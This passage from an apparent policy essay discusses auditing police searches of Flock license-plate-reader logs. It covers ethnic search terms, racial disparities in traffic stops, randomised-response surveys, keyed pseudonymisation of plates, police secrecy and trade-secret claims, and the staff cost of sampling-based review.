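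Most of the police forces EFF quotes conceded that the wording was wrong. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had run more than 150 such searches, defended it, saying that detectives must use the exact identifiers attached to a case to retrieve information. But the system finds cars by plate or description, so the reason entered does not affect the results. A case number would have worked as well, as a police representative in Irvine, California, suggested.

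An ethnic term in the log doesn't show that ethnicity prompted the search. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their two dozen entries all came from one inquiry into suspected contracting fraud. EFF also removed one agency from its list after learning that the term in its log was a person's name. An auditor should ask for the case file behind each entry and check whether a witness had described the suspect. The auditor could also compare how many searches the same force ran for similar frauds with no ethnic label.

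Keyword searches like EFF's may soon find much less. An officer who picks "fraud" from a menu leaves no record of their thinking, so later audits will have to examine whom officers searched for and stopped.

### Measuring race or status without a new sensitive record

EFF reports that 84% of drivers stopped in Flock-related incidents in Oak Park, Illinois, were Black, while 19% of the village's residents are Black. The gap is large enough to deserve an inquiry, but residents are a poor benchmark because Oak Park borders Chicago and many drivers live elsewhere. Researchers on traffic stops sometimes compare against drivers who were in crashes but not at fault, because they are closer to a random sample of people on the road.

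Police stop reports and crash reports often record drivers' race already, so an auditor doesn't need a database of it to do this. The auditor can draw 400 of each, count them by group on the department's premises, and keep only the totals. As with the Dutch student grants, a body that already holds the sensitive field can do the matching and return rounded figures. The published tables should leave out any group with fewer than ten people, because in a small school "one Somali family" is enough to identify the family.

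Immigration status is more dangerous to record, but an audit can often avoid recording it by examining the agencies that receive the data instead of the family. It can count how many searches came from agencies with 287(g) powers, how many listed an immigration reason, and how many had a judge's warrant.

Most school boards would do better to fix their truancy letters than to find out whether they fall mostly on undocumented families. A board that did need to know could use a survey method called randomised response. Each parent tosses a coin in private, ticks "yes" on heads, and on tails answers truthfully whether anyone at home lacks lawful status. If 60% of 400 parents who received a letter tick "yes", the true share is about 20% (twice 60%, minus 100%), but no single "yes" proves anything about a household. The board would put the same question to parents who got no letter, for comparison.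 The margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 4 for a direct question, and families may not trust the coin to protect them.

The auditor's copy of a log is also sensitive, because it lists whom the police were looking for. Replacing each plate with a code made with a secret key would hide the plate, but a code from a public formula would not, since a computer can try every possible seven-character plate in minutes. If the vendor held the key and kept each plate's code constant for a month, a camera owner could see that somebody had searched for one car 200 times without learning which car it was. A constant code for each officer would work the same way.

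### Secrecy, trade secrets and cost

Police have a serious reason to limit who reads the logs. In Oconee County, South Carolina, the council asked for the unredacted log in August 2026, after Sheriff Mike Crenshaw acknowledged disciplining an employee for misuse. Crenshaw replied that entries contain plates, suspected crimes and case numbers, and that some of those cases involve children or victims of sexual assault. He offered redacted records, or inspection at his office without copying, and asked the state's attorney general for advice. Either offer would let the council check most of what it needs, as long as the council chooses which entries to see. An auditor could also wait until a case has closed before reading its entries.

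Flock says it removes names and plates to protect officer safety and the integrity of investigations. Nick Hidalgo of the ACLU of Northern California responds that the legal privilege for investigations requires a definite prospect of criminal enforcement, so it cannot cover millions of routine searches. Hidalgo and Maass also say that California law requires agencies to keep the username and plate for every search. Replacing them with keyed codes would address Flock's concern about exposure, but agencies subject to the California rule would still need the original entries.

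Vendors may also treat their software as a trade secret. Secrecy is reasonable for the rules their audit tools use, because an officer who knew that a tool flags 50 searches of one license plate could stop at 49. But an auditor can test a tool without seeing its code, just as a reviewer can compare error rates between groups using only a system's results. For example, a supervisor could run ten agreed fake searches that the tool should catch and count how many it flags.

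The objection to audits that most often prevails unchallenged is that they take too much staff time. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that review means little when the reviewers are short of time. The Ark calculates that checking 1% of Tiburon's outside searches would take about 2,000 phone calls a month. But a sample's precision depends on how many entries it contains, and hardly at all on what share of the log they make up. Three hundred case-file checks a month, at 20 minutes each, would take 100 hours.

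Small agencies don't each have to pay for those hours. In a sample from the North Carolina log, 84% of searches covered more than 1,000 networks. Each of those searches is recorded in more than 1,000 logs, so a single state office could check it once for all of them. The searching agency can also do much of the checking. Every month, captains in Oconee County compare each search with its case, and an officer whose reason is unclear has three days to explain it in writing.

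An outside agency has little reason to take that trouble unless it loses something by not replying. In January 2026, Tiburon's police wrote to 21 agencies, giving them 30 days to explain suspicious searches. Shortly after the deadline, the town had no record of any reply. It had cut off ten agencies by late March. A sharing agreement could instead end an agency's access automatically after 30 days without an explanation, and restore it when the explanation arrives.
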